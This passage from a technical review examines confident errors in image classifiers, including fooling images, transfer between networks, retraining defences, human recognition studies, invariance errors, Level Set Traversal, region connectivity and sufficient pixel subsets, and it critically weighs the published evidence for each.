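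Suhail and Sethi add a new way to search for confident errors, but they give thin evidence for the method and little new evidence about how common or serious such errors are. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their results consist of sample images with confidences close to 1. They describe the images as "distinctly different from anything the model was trained on", but do not measure the distance to the nearest training image or ask people what the images show. The loss doesn't push the generator away from the training data either, so a convincing digit would score as well as a nonsense image. They also give no success rate over a large batch, so it is hard to tell how reliably the generator works or how varied its output is. They warn about safety-critical applications but did not test an attack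 on any real system.

### From one network to another

To test whether fooling images depend on accidents of one network's training, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and showed them to another. When the two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both networks had at least 99% confidence in that label for only 6.1%. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Transfer was weaker between ImageNet networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, agreement by chance would be far lower, so the networks must share some of the features that the search exploits.

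Nonsense images can still receive high confidence when the outputs of several networks are averaged. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the mean confidence of three networks, two of which had very similar designs. After 4,000 generations, they had images with at least 90% mean confidence for 231 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%.

Borji's images transfer less well as the task gets harder. A second network kept the original label on about 97% of them for MNIST, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These images start as real pictures, so part of the agreement may come from what remains of the pictured object.

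The original searches also work on later networks. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reran both encodings on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020 that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They also introduced a simpler search, called SPOOF, which starts from a black image. At each step it gives one colour channel of one random pixel a random value, and it keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, in per cent, with the average number of queries to the network per class:

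| Search | Queries | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns | 2,000 | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
| CPPN patterns | 50,000 | 99.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

Nguyen and colleagues found a low median confidence for static on AlexNet, apparently because they stopped the search too early. A longer search with a larger population reached 99.9%. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three networks, was far easier to fool with static than the two convolutional networks. SPOOF needed to change only 1% to 4% of the pixels, and on ResNet-50 it took about 35 minutes, compared with 75 hours for the long CPPN search.

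Some classes were harder to fool than the medians suggest. SPOOF's mean confidence on AlexNet was only 75.4%, so a minority of classes must have scored much lower. The speed of a step-by-step search is at best indirect evidence of how much of the input space is classified confidently, because the search needs only a path along which confidence keeps rising. This limits the interpretation by Gupta and colleagues, who take the ease of fooling ViT-B/16 as a sign that high-confidence images are abundant in noise.

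ViT-B/16 is also several years old. There appear to be no published tests of these searches on image classifiers first released in 2025 or 2026, and even Borji's 2026 experiments use older convolutional networks.

### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious response is to train on the images that fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues put CPPN images that had fooled one network into a new class, trained another network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search again on the new network.

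Retraining on fooling images did not stop MNIST networks from being fooled. The training set gained 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 in each later round, until they made up about a quarter of it. Evolution still found images that the fifteenth network in the series assigned to digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered in the next round each time.

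On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on the original photographs. This required 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an average class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the result differs from MNIST because CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. A CPPN rarely produces the textures and lighting of a photograph, but it can produce strokes, and a digit is a few strokes on a plain background.

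To test what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. It assigned 45 of them to the new fooling class, so it had learned to recognise the style of CPPN images rather than the absence of an object. This makes another CPPN search harder, but it gives little reason to expect protection against static or images made by gradient ascent. The retraining experiments used only CPPN images.

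Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 training images in the extra class, but they retrained only the last layer of each network. On AlexNet, the median for the CPPN search fell from 90.8% to 84.0%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a much larger drop, possibly because they had trained the whole network, whereas a new last layer can only recombine features that the network already computes. Retraining the last layer was enough in one case, direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. With three times as many queries as before, SPOOF still reached medians of at least 97% on all three retrained networks.

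A more thorough form of retraining adds new fooling images throughout training. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) starts with a "garbage" class of random noise and, after every pass through the data, adds images from a generator trained against the current classifier. When the researchers trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, or the reverse, the classifier put most of the unfamiliar images in the garbage class. However, those test images were not optimised to fool it. A harder test is to search for new fooling images against the finished network, and LeNet kept failing that test.

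Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, does not seem to help either. Borji found that it did not reduce the success of his label-keeping attack.

### People can often guess the label

Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing this claim on people. Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They recruited about 200 people online for most of their experiments, told them a machine had named each image, and asked them to guess the name. In one version they simply asked "What is this?" and supplied a list of labels.

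Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later recalculated the results as average agreement, meaning the share of images on which a participant chose the network's label. The table puts the two measures side by side for the experiments on fooling images:

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one, 48 patterns | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
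| Network's first or second choice, 48 patterns | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Every average is above chance, including the one for static, so the evolved images are not all meaningless. Zhou and Firestone do not claim that people spontaneously recognise them. They compare the images to a cloud that resembles a dog but does not appear to be one. A person can distinguish resembling a dog from being one, but a classifier without a "none of these" class has to pick the best label available.

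The share of participants who scored above chance makes their agreement with the network look stronger than it is. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person guessing at random would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would be counted as agreeing under this rule. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

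Agreement also varied greatly between images. In the 48-label task, it was at or below chance for 21 images. The pattern that AlexNet labels "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence, so it should not count as a fooling image. Other images have one relevant feature, such as the glowing orange curve in an image that AlexNet classifies as a volcano. When Dujmović and colleagues offered labels that fit such features equally well (volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp for the orange curve), average agreement on ten images was 28.5%, compared with 25% by chance and 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out bad labels, whereas the network had over 99% confidence in one label out of 1,000.

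The choice of competing labels was partly subjective, and a researcher who looks for tempting alternatives will tend to find them. The experiments on other kinds of static avoid this problem. Dujmović and colleagues used gradient steps to turn random pixels into images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified with over 99% confidence. They then asked 200 people which of three such images contained a given object. People agreed with the classifier at chance level, and no single image did significantly better. Participants were also at chance on the static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for MNIST. The original description of these images as unrecognizable to people therefore seems accurate.

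Networks can share features that people do not use. From 10,000 evolved images, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks placed in the same class with high confidence. People then chose between the networks' label and alternatives based on what other people had said the images looked like. They chose the networks' label less often than chance, which was likely given how the alternatives were selected. The result does show that people interpreted these images differently from the networks, which agreed with one another.

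Both groups of researchers made participants choose from the options given, so neither measured how often people would answer "none of these". Borji's test offers a "cannot tell" option, but only five people have taken the test.

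## Following a confident region into images of other classes

Fooling images show that confident regions contain static and abstract patterns. Researchers test whether the same regions also contain clear pictures of other classes by altering a photograph that a network classifies correctly while keeping the network's output the same. If people then see a different object, the network has made an invariance error.

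### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define this error alongside the adversarial example. Let D(x) be the class a network predicts for x and o(x) the reference label. When someone changes x into x*, the two errors are:

- adversarial example: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x)
- invariance error: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x)

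If the network classifies x correctly, it misclassifies x* in both an adversarial example and an invariance error. In an adversarial example, the network's prediction changes although the true class is still the same. In an invariance error, the true class changes and the network keeps its original prediction. The usual definition of an adversarial example also limits the size of the change from x to x*, while an invariance error can involve a change of any size.

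An ordinary network discards information at every layer, which makes it hard to work back from an output to all the images that produce it. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network, the fully invertible RevNet, that discards nothing until the end. It turns d input numbers into d output numbers through steps that each have an exact inverse. The first few outputs serve as the logits, one per class, and the classifier ignores the rest. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 numbers, so 1,000 of the outputs would be logits and the classifier would ignore the other 149,528. The network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs, about as many as ResNet-18 (30.4%) and more than ResNet-50 (24.7%).

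With this network, making an invariance error takes a single calculation. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. By construction, the resulting image gets exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first photograph. In the published examples it looks like the second, which the construction did not guarantee. A gradient search produced similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the invertible design is not the cause. The researchers do not report how often people would agree that the class has changed.

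An artificial task with points in 100 dimensions avoids the need for human judgement, because each point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10 and its label is the sphere. A network trained on this task reached 100% accuracy, but in some directions a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A classifier that reads only 40 of the 100 coordinates would behave this way. Those 40 coordinates have a combined length of about 0.63 on the inner sphere and 6.3 on the outer, so a cut-off of 2 separates nearly all points correctly. Scaling up the other 60 coordinates of an inner point until its total length is 10 moves it to the outer sphere, but the classifier still assigns it to the inner one.

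Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the cross-entropy loss. In their account, once a few features predict the labels well, this loss does not push a network to use the other features that carry information about the class. As evidence, they trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first one did not use, and it did even better than the first. They then changed the loss so that training removes class information from the unused numbers. On handwritten digits, swapping those numbers now changed only the style of the digit.

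They also tested the new loss on digits with an added pixel whose position gave away the class. When they removed the pixel at test time, the error rate was 57.1% with the ordinary loss and 34.7% with the new one. With background textures as the clue instead, the error rates were 73.7% and 60.0%. The new loss reduces the network's reliance on a few convenient features, but much of it remains. The loss also requires an invertible network.

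### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a search that works on ordinary networks, called Level Set Traversal. A level set contains all inputs to which the network gives the same confidence for a class. If an image x(t) moves within the level set for class y, p_y stays constant, so its derivative is zero:

∇p_y(x(t)) · x′(t) = 0.

The direction of movement must therefore be perpendicular to the gradient. This condition is one equation in d unknowns, so it leaves d − 1 independent directions, or 150,527 for the photograph above.

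The search starts from a source photograph of class y and moves towards a target photograph x_t of another class:

1. Compute the remaining difference Δ = x_t − x and the gradient g of the loss −log p_y at the current image x.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, and move a fraction η = 0.01 of what is left:

   x → x + η(Δ − (g·Δ/‖g‖²) g).

3. Take a small step against g, which raises p_y again. The level set curves, so a straight step along it can lose confidence. This correction changes no pixel by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.
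4. Stop if confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source photograph. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

In three dimensions, removing the part of Δ along the gradient g can shorten Δ considerably. If Δ = (3, 4, 12) and g = (0, 0, 2), the part along g is (0, 0, 12), and the remaining (3, 4, 0) has only 38% of the original length. In 150,528 dimensions, the part of Δ along an unrelated direction typically has about 1/388 of Δ's length, so removing it leaves the length almost unchanged.

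The measurements indicate that the search moves almost straight towards the target. A search that lost no progress to the gradient would close 1% of the remaining gap at each step, so every 100 steps would reduce the gap to 37% of its previous size. On ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference from the target fell from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200, which is also a reduction to 37%.

The correction in step 3 matters more. Without it, the largest pixel difference from the target at the end of a search averaged 0.234, compared with 0.045 with the correction. Even a correction of 0.0002 per pixel was enough to get that close.

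### Results on ImageNet

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the search from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets from other classes for each. They tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each in an ordinary version and one trained on adversarial examples that change each pixel by up to 4/255. The table gives averages:

| Network | Confidence on source | Confidence on straight paths | Confidence over triangles | Largest pixel difference from target |
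|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.746 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.116 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.821 |

Each straight path runs from the source photograph to the final image of the search, through blends of the two. The search controls confidence only along its own route, so the value of 0.96 for ResNet-50 on the straight paths is a separate finding. It shows that the region for "goose" has straight arms reaching from a goose photograph to images that look like terriers, meerkats and cleavers. Just beyond the end of an arm, confidence drops sharply. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that there may be as many arms as there are images in all other classes, extrapolating from five targets per photograph.

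Each triangle has the source photograph at one corner and two final images at the others. The researchers measured confidence in the source class at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. If these points form a regular grid, 21 of them lie on the two straight paths from the source photograph to the final images, which the previous column covers. For an ordinary ResNet-50, average confidence is 0.96 on those paths and 0.56 over the whole triangle, which implies only about 0.37 at the other 45 points. The model is therefore much more confident along the paths than between them.

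Adversarial training raised the average over triangles from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50. Part of the increase could be because the adversarially trained network's final images are further from their targets, but this effect seems too small to explain all of it. The average tends to be higher when the search stops early, and the ordinary network's average fell from 0.91 after 100 steps to 0.56 after 400. The adversarially trained network's final images have a root-mean-square difference of 0.029 from their targets. The ordinary network's average was 0.61 at a difference of 0.019 and 0.70 at 0.052, both well below 0.83.

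Adversarial training does not always enlarge the confident region. On DeiT-S, it lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59. Confidence on the source photographs also fell, from 0.85 to 0.76, but allowing for this does not reverse the result. The share of each triangle with confidence no more than 0.1 below the source photograph's fell from 67% to 43%. With a margin of 0.3, the share was similar, at 73% without adversarial training and 76% with it.

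On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks had confidence at least 0.1 below that of the source photograph over less than 1% of the triangles, compared with 19% for an ordinary network. However, they were also less confident on the source photographs, averaging 0.63 to 0.75 compared with the ordinary network's 0.99. Over the triangles they averaged 0.79, 0.87 and 0.89, higher than on the source photographs and close to the ordinary network's 0.86. The rarity of large drops therefore does not show that these networks have larger confident regions at a fixed threshold such as 0.99.

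Balasubramanian and colleagues use a linear model to explain why resistance to small changes might come with insensitivity to large ones. Suppose a function multiplies one input by 1 and another by 0.001, so it hardly responds to the second. Multiplying the whole function by 1,000 makes it respond to the second input, but also makes it 1,000 times as sensitive to the first. This trade-off is unavoidable only while the ratio between the two multipliers stays fixed, and training can change that ratio.

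### Invariance errors or ordinary adversarial examples?

The final images for the ordinary ResNet-50 are very close to their targets. The largest pixel difference is 0.046 (about 12/255), and the root-mean-square difference is 0.008 (about 2/255). If the network classifies the target correctly, the final image is also an adversarial example of that target, as with the goose and the terrier. The final image alone therefore adds little to what ordinary adversarial attacks had shown.

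Median confidence stayed close to 1 along the whole straight line, including 90% of the way to the final image, where the picture is a terrier with a faint goose over it. The rate at which the gap closed suggests that two random photographs have a root-mean-square difference of about 0.39, so this picture differs from the terrier photograph by about 0.04, or ten 8-bit steps. Most people would probably still see a terrier, but a search limited to changes of 4/255 or even 8/255 per pixel would miss this picture. At the halfway point, people might hesitate between the two animals, so confidence near 1 in either is hard to justify.

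For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference is 0.746, nearly 48 times the training budget. The root-mean-square difference is only 0.029, so the large changes must be limited to a small share of the pixels. These images are invariance errors, which the training was not meant to prevent. The training covers only a small neighbourhood of each photograph, so the "goose" region can still extend into the much larger set of images that people would call terriers. Even if the prediction is certified to stay the same throughout such a neighbourhood, there can be invariance errors inside it.

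It is less certain how clearly people would see the target's class, because the researchers relied on their own inspection and automatic similarity measures. By those measures, the images for the adversarially trained DeiT-S were the least like their targets, and some contain visible traces of the source.

Standard attacks produce similar endpoints, but confidence does not stay high on the straight line between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs and used such an attack to alter the first in each pair so that ResNet-50 would assign it to the class of the second. ResNet-50 gave both the altered photograph and the second one high confidence for that class, but the median confidence fell almost to zero on the line between them.

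This difference is also evidence against treating the logits as linear over long distances. Suppose the "goose" logit leads the "terrier" logit by 10 on a goose photograph and trails it by 10 on a terrier photograph. An attack adds a pattern to the terrier that shifts the balance by 20 towards "goose". If the logits were linear, a blend with a share α of the altered terrier would have a lead of

10(1 − α) + (−10 + 20)α = 10

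at every point, and any successful pattern would give a confident path. In practice, the patterns from standard attacks must lose much of their effect on blended images. Level Set Traversal builds its pattern from corrections at hundreds of points between the two photographs and smooths them over successive steps, which probably explains why its pattern works along the whole line.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar contrast on GoogLeNet with 5,000 pairs of each kind. The highest loss on the straight line averaged 5.82 (equivalent to 0.3% confidence) between a real photograph and an adversarial example of the same predicted class, and 2.27 (10% confidence) between two real photographs. They also found a route off the straight line, with high confidence all the way, from a real photograph of a golf ball to an image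 of a revolver that the network classifies as a golf ball. To build it, they replaced the highest-loss point on the line with a nearby low-loss image and repeated this on each half. The experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues rules out only a confident straight path, although they describe standard attacks as "disconnected".

Vrabel and colleagues also used the bump in the loss to detect adversarial examples, by checking for it along the straight line from each test image to a fixed photograph of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right 93.7% of the time against one advanced attack but only 69.8% against a simple one-step attack. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. An attacker could run Level Set Traversal from the fixed photograph, and the line between it and the resulting image would probably have no bump.

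### Inputs with the same internal features

ReLU units are one source of invariance, because they output zero whether they receive −1 or −50. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, use this property to describe sets of inputs that produce the same features in a layer. Every later layer then produces the same values, including the network's final output.

Suppose a layer has d inputs, and N₊ of its units are active for a target image. For another input to match the target's features, each active unit must receive the same value as it does for the target, which gives N₊ equations. Each inactive unit only has to receive a value at or below zero. These conditions define a convex polytope, a flat-sided set that may extend without limit, with at least d − N₊ dimensions. One of the networks in the study had 784 inputs and 256 units in its first hidden layer.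 Even with every unit active, at least 528 dimensions would remain, regardless of the training data.

To find part of such a polytope, Li and colleagues searched for images that push one inactive unit as far below zero as possible while keeping the other conditions approximately true. Each search gave one corner, and they found five corners per polytope. They then drew 2,000 random blends of these corners. The network gave all 2,000 the target's class, with confidence of about 1.0 on MNIST and between 0.963 and 0.996 on ImageNet with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. One MNIST polytope started from a different digit, and the network classified every blend as a 7 even though the corners are clearly not 7s.

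The corners were 12% to 24% as far apart as two typical images, but people hardly notice the differences because most are in fine detail. So the researchers repeated the ImageNet search using only blends of patches from real photographs, which made the differences more visible. In one case they started from a photograph of a church and matched the features of a cleaver. The network classified all 2,000 blends as "cleaver", but its average confidence was lower, at 0.80.

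Blends of five corners cover at most four dimensions, so the experiment samples a very thin slice of the predicted set. As Li and colleagues argue, more training data cannot remove the polytopes, because the architecture produces them. But training does change the weights, and whether a polytope contains clear pictures of another class depends on those weights.

### One connected region or many pieces

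A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether the class regions of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet, are connected. Their algorithm first tries the straight line between two images with the same predicted class. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm makes the smallest change that brings the midpoint back, then repeats the process on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs of real photographs, all 1,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example, and all 1,000 pairs of a photograph and altered random noise.

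The region is still far from convex. A random blend of two photographs with the same predicted class kept that class about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

The repair step makes the algorithm's success less surprising. A small change is often enough to move an ordinary network's prediction to another class, so each class region passes close to many images, and the algorithm can route its path through these nearby points. Connectedness may therefore result partly from the same weakness that adversarial examples exploit.

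A single connected region can look like several separate ones in a two-dimensional slice, because the areas may join outside the slice. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) measures a network's complexity by counting the connected regions in low-dimensional parts of the input space, so a high count there does not rule out a single connected region in the full space.

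Fawzi and colleagues also checked only the predicted class, not its confidence. With 1,000 classes, a network can predict a class with only 10% confidence, so a path through that class's region may leave the confident part. The search by Vrabel and colleagues is closer to the question here, because they accepted a path only if the loss along it stayed below 0.001, which means a confidence of at least 99.9%. They found such paths in every example they tried, including one between a recognisable synthetic golf ball and a meaningless pattern.

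In some networks, connectedness follows from the design. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) points out that each class region is convex in the space of logits and that invertible networks preserve connectedness. The same holds for confident regions, because p_k ≥ τ is equivalent to

Σ exp(z_j − z_k) ≤ 1/τ − 1, summed over the other classes j,

which also defines a convex set. An invertible classifier whose outputs cover the whole space must therefore have one connected confident region per class. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves, under conditions on the activation function, that ordinary networks also have connected class regions if no layer is wider than the input. One extra unit is enough to allow separate pieces.

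Most image networks are much wider than that. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026), the first layer of a small network turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. The width theorem does not apply to this network, so experiments have to settle the question.

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that confident regions are connected mainly because input space has so many dimensions. If small cells of input space received labels at random, with a 10% chance of any given label, a cell in 3,072 dimensions would have 6,144 neighbours and share its label with about 614 of them, so a path would be easy to find. The researchers acknowledge that the cells of a real network are not independent, and they present the idea as a conjecture. However, they found a low-loss path in an untrained network, which suggests that connectedness does not require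 learning.

Training seems to make the regions simpler. Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether class regions have holes. They joined four images of the same predicted class in a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of images that all keep that class. They filled all 6,000 loops on six ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for untrained ones. The other 643 reached the method's limit on how finely it could divide the surface, which does not prove that those regions have holes. The researchers also had to adjust the untrained networks' logits, because otherwise the networks predicted one class for almost every input.

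In a control test on an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least half an 8-bit step per pixel, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. The method checks the predicted class only at sampled points and allows values outside the valid pixel range. It also moves points back into the class with small adversarial changes, so a filled loop does not mean the images on the surface look like members of the class.

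## Confident classification from a fraction of the pixels

Level Set Traversal turns one picture into another while keeping a network's output fixed. Removing most of a picture can also leave the output unchanged. If a network labels a photograph "frog" with 99% confidence and still does so after someone blanks out 95% of it, the blanked image is in the confident region for "frog". The remaining pixels come unaltered from a real photograph of a frog, unlike those of a fooling image.

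Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call such a set of remaining pixels a sufficient input subset. They mask a pixel by replacing its value with the average over the dataset. Let x_S be the image x with every pixel outside the set S masked. S is sufficient for class k at threshold τ if p_k(x_S) ≥ τ, and minimal if no smaller subset of S is sufficient.

### Backward selection

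An image with p pixels has 2^p subsets, far too many to check. Backward selection instead masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the remaining pixel whose masking leaves confidence highest. It continues until the whole image is masked, even after confidence drops below τ, because confidence can recover. It then restores pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches τ. Masking any single pixel of the resulting subset would take confidence below τ, but the image may contain a smaller subset that also reaches τ.

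Take a two-class linear classifier and an image of five pixels, which contribute 3, 2.5, 1, 0.5 and −2 to the score. A masked pixel contributes 0, and τ is 0.99.

| Contributions left | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.5, 1, 0.5, −2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 3, 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 3, 2.5, 1 | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| 3, 2.5 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |

The sufficient subset is the two pixels that contribute 3 and 2.5. Confidence is higher on these two than on the whole image because the search began by masking the one pixel that lowered the class score.

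A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the full procedure runs the network about half a million times, which takes 30 to 60 seconds. A 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph would need about 4 billion runs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) therefore use the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates the effect of masking each remaining pixel in one calculation. Their batched version masks 100 pixels at a time, choosing those estimated to reduce confidence least, and needs about 900 such calculations. Its subsets may be larger than the full procedure's, but they are still sufficient, because the algorithm checks the network's confidence on them.

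### How few pixels are enough

At a confidence threshold of 0.99, the average subset covered 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image for ResNet20, 2.5% for ResNet18 and 2.2% for VGG16, or 22 to 26 pixels. These averages include only test images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Temperature scaling raised the average to 3.5% for ResNet18 and 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence with VGG16. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.9, the average subset covered 9.1% of the image for Inception v3. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds.

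Carter and colleagues say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in a part that means nothing to people. To test how well people could classify images from some of their pixels, they showed four volunteers masked versions of 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels left, the volunteers got 19.2% right, compared with 10% by chance and about 94% for people on whole images. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. Four people are a small sample, and they had no chance to practise on masked images, but they could not recognise most of the images when only 5% of the pixels were left.

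Subset size depends heavily on the search method, so ranking networks by it is risky. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used a different search on 15 ImageNet networks and required only that the top class stay the same, at any confidence. The average subset was 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion parameters, and 23.9% for Inception v3. Carter and colleagues had found much smaller subsets for Inception v3 while demanding 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues started only from confidently classified images, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap would also appear if the search used by Kelly and colleagues missed small subsets.

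The two groups also report opposite results for misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones at every threshold, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation harms accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found that the subsets for misclassified images were larger, by 2.6% of the image area. The two studies used different datasets and rules for sufficiency, so neither result is a reliable way to tell which predictions are wrong in general.

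### Do the pixels carry real information?

The masked images are a hard case for the definition of a confident error because the result depends on the reference label. The prediction is correct under the benchmark label, which is still "frog". But a person who sees only 51 pixels, 5% of the image, would usually have to answer "cannot tell", and if that is the reference label, 99% confidence in "frog" is an error.

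The prediction would be easier to defend if the pixels really did indicate a frog. To test this, Carter and colleagues used backward selection to keep 5% of each training and test image, then trained new networks on these subsets alone. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent:

| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
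| Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The second row mostly confirms that the search worked, since it chose pixels to preserve the network's prediction. The fourth row is the main evidence for Carter and colleagues' conclusion that the subsets are valid statistical patterns in the benchmark. On ImageNet, Inception v3 trained and tested on selected 10% pixel subsets reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% on full images.

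However, the choice of pixels could itself reveal which class the selecting network predicted. That network chooses the pixels in the test images too, and its choice depends on its prediction.

The results with mixed architectures support this reading. ResNet20's accuracy rose from 92.5% on full images to 94.9% when it was trained and tested on pixel subsets selected by ResNet18. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.5% on subsets selected by ResNet20. In both cases, accuracy was close to that of the network that selected the pixels. Removing 95% of an image cannot add information about the object it shows, so ResNet20's improvement must come from the selection.

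The random subsets avoid this problem, because no network chose them. Accuracy of 50% to 54% on CIFAR-10 shows that a few scattered pixels carry information about the class. For Inception v3, random 10% subsets gave 64.5%, not far below the selected ones. It is unclear how much the selected pixels add beyond this. One test would be to train a network on the positions of the selected pixels without their colours. If it still did well, the positions alone would be revealing the class. Carter and colleagues do not report such a test.

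### A fault of the data or of the classifier

Carter and colleagues attribute overinterpretation mostly to the data, calling it "a statistical property of common benchmarks". Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would accept it as a reason. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. In one ImageNet photograph labelled "pizza", the sufficient subset lies mainly on the plate and the table. If such patterns occur in both the training and the test images, test accuracy cannot reveal that a network relies on them.

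Bamboo makes a panda more likely, but a classifier shouldn't be 90% confident that it sees one when the rest of the picture is missing. Networks trained on the same data also respond to different pixels. Carter and colleagues took pixel subsets selected using one ResNet18 and showed them to a second, trained on the same full images from different starting weights. The second network classified only 25.8% of them correctly. If the data contains many shortcuts, as the researchers suggest, the training run determines which ones a network uses.

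Subset size also depends on the classifier, even when the dataset stays the same. Carter and colleagues averaged the logits of five ResNet18 networks and found that the ensemble needed larger pixel subsets than its members. Accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1%. Larger subsets are expected because the pixels must now produce a confident prediction from several networks combined. They do not show that any one network uses more meaningful features.

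Their other remedy, input dropout, sets a random 20% of pixels to zero in both training and test images. It also increased subset size. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary images but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones, and the other two networks showed the same pattern. The improvement on corrupted images is better evidence of a real benefit than the larger subsets, though some of those corruptions are pixel noise.

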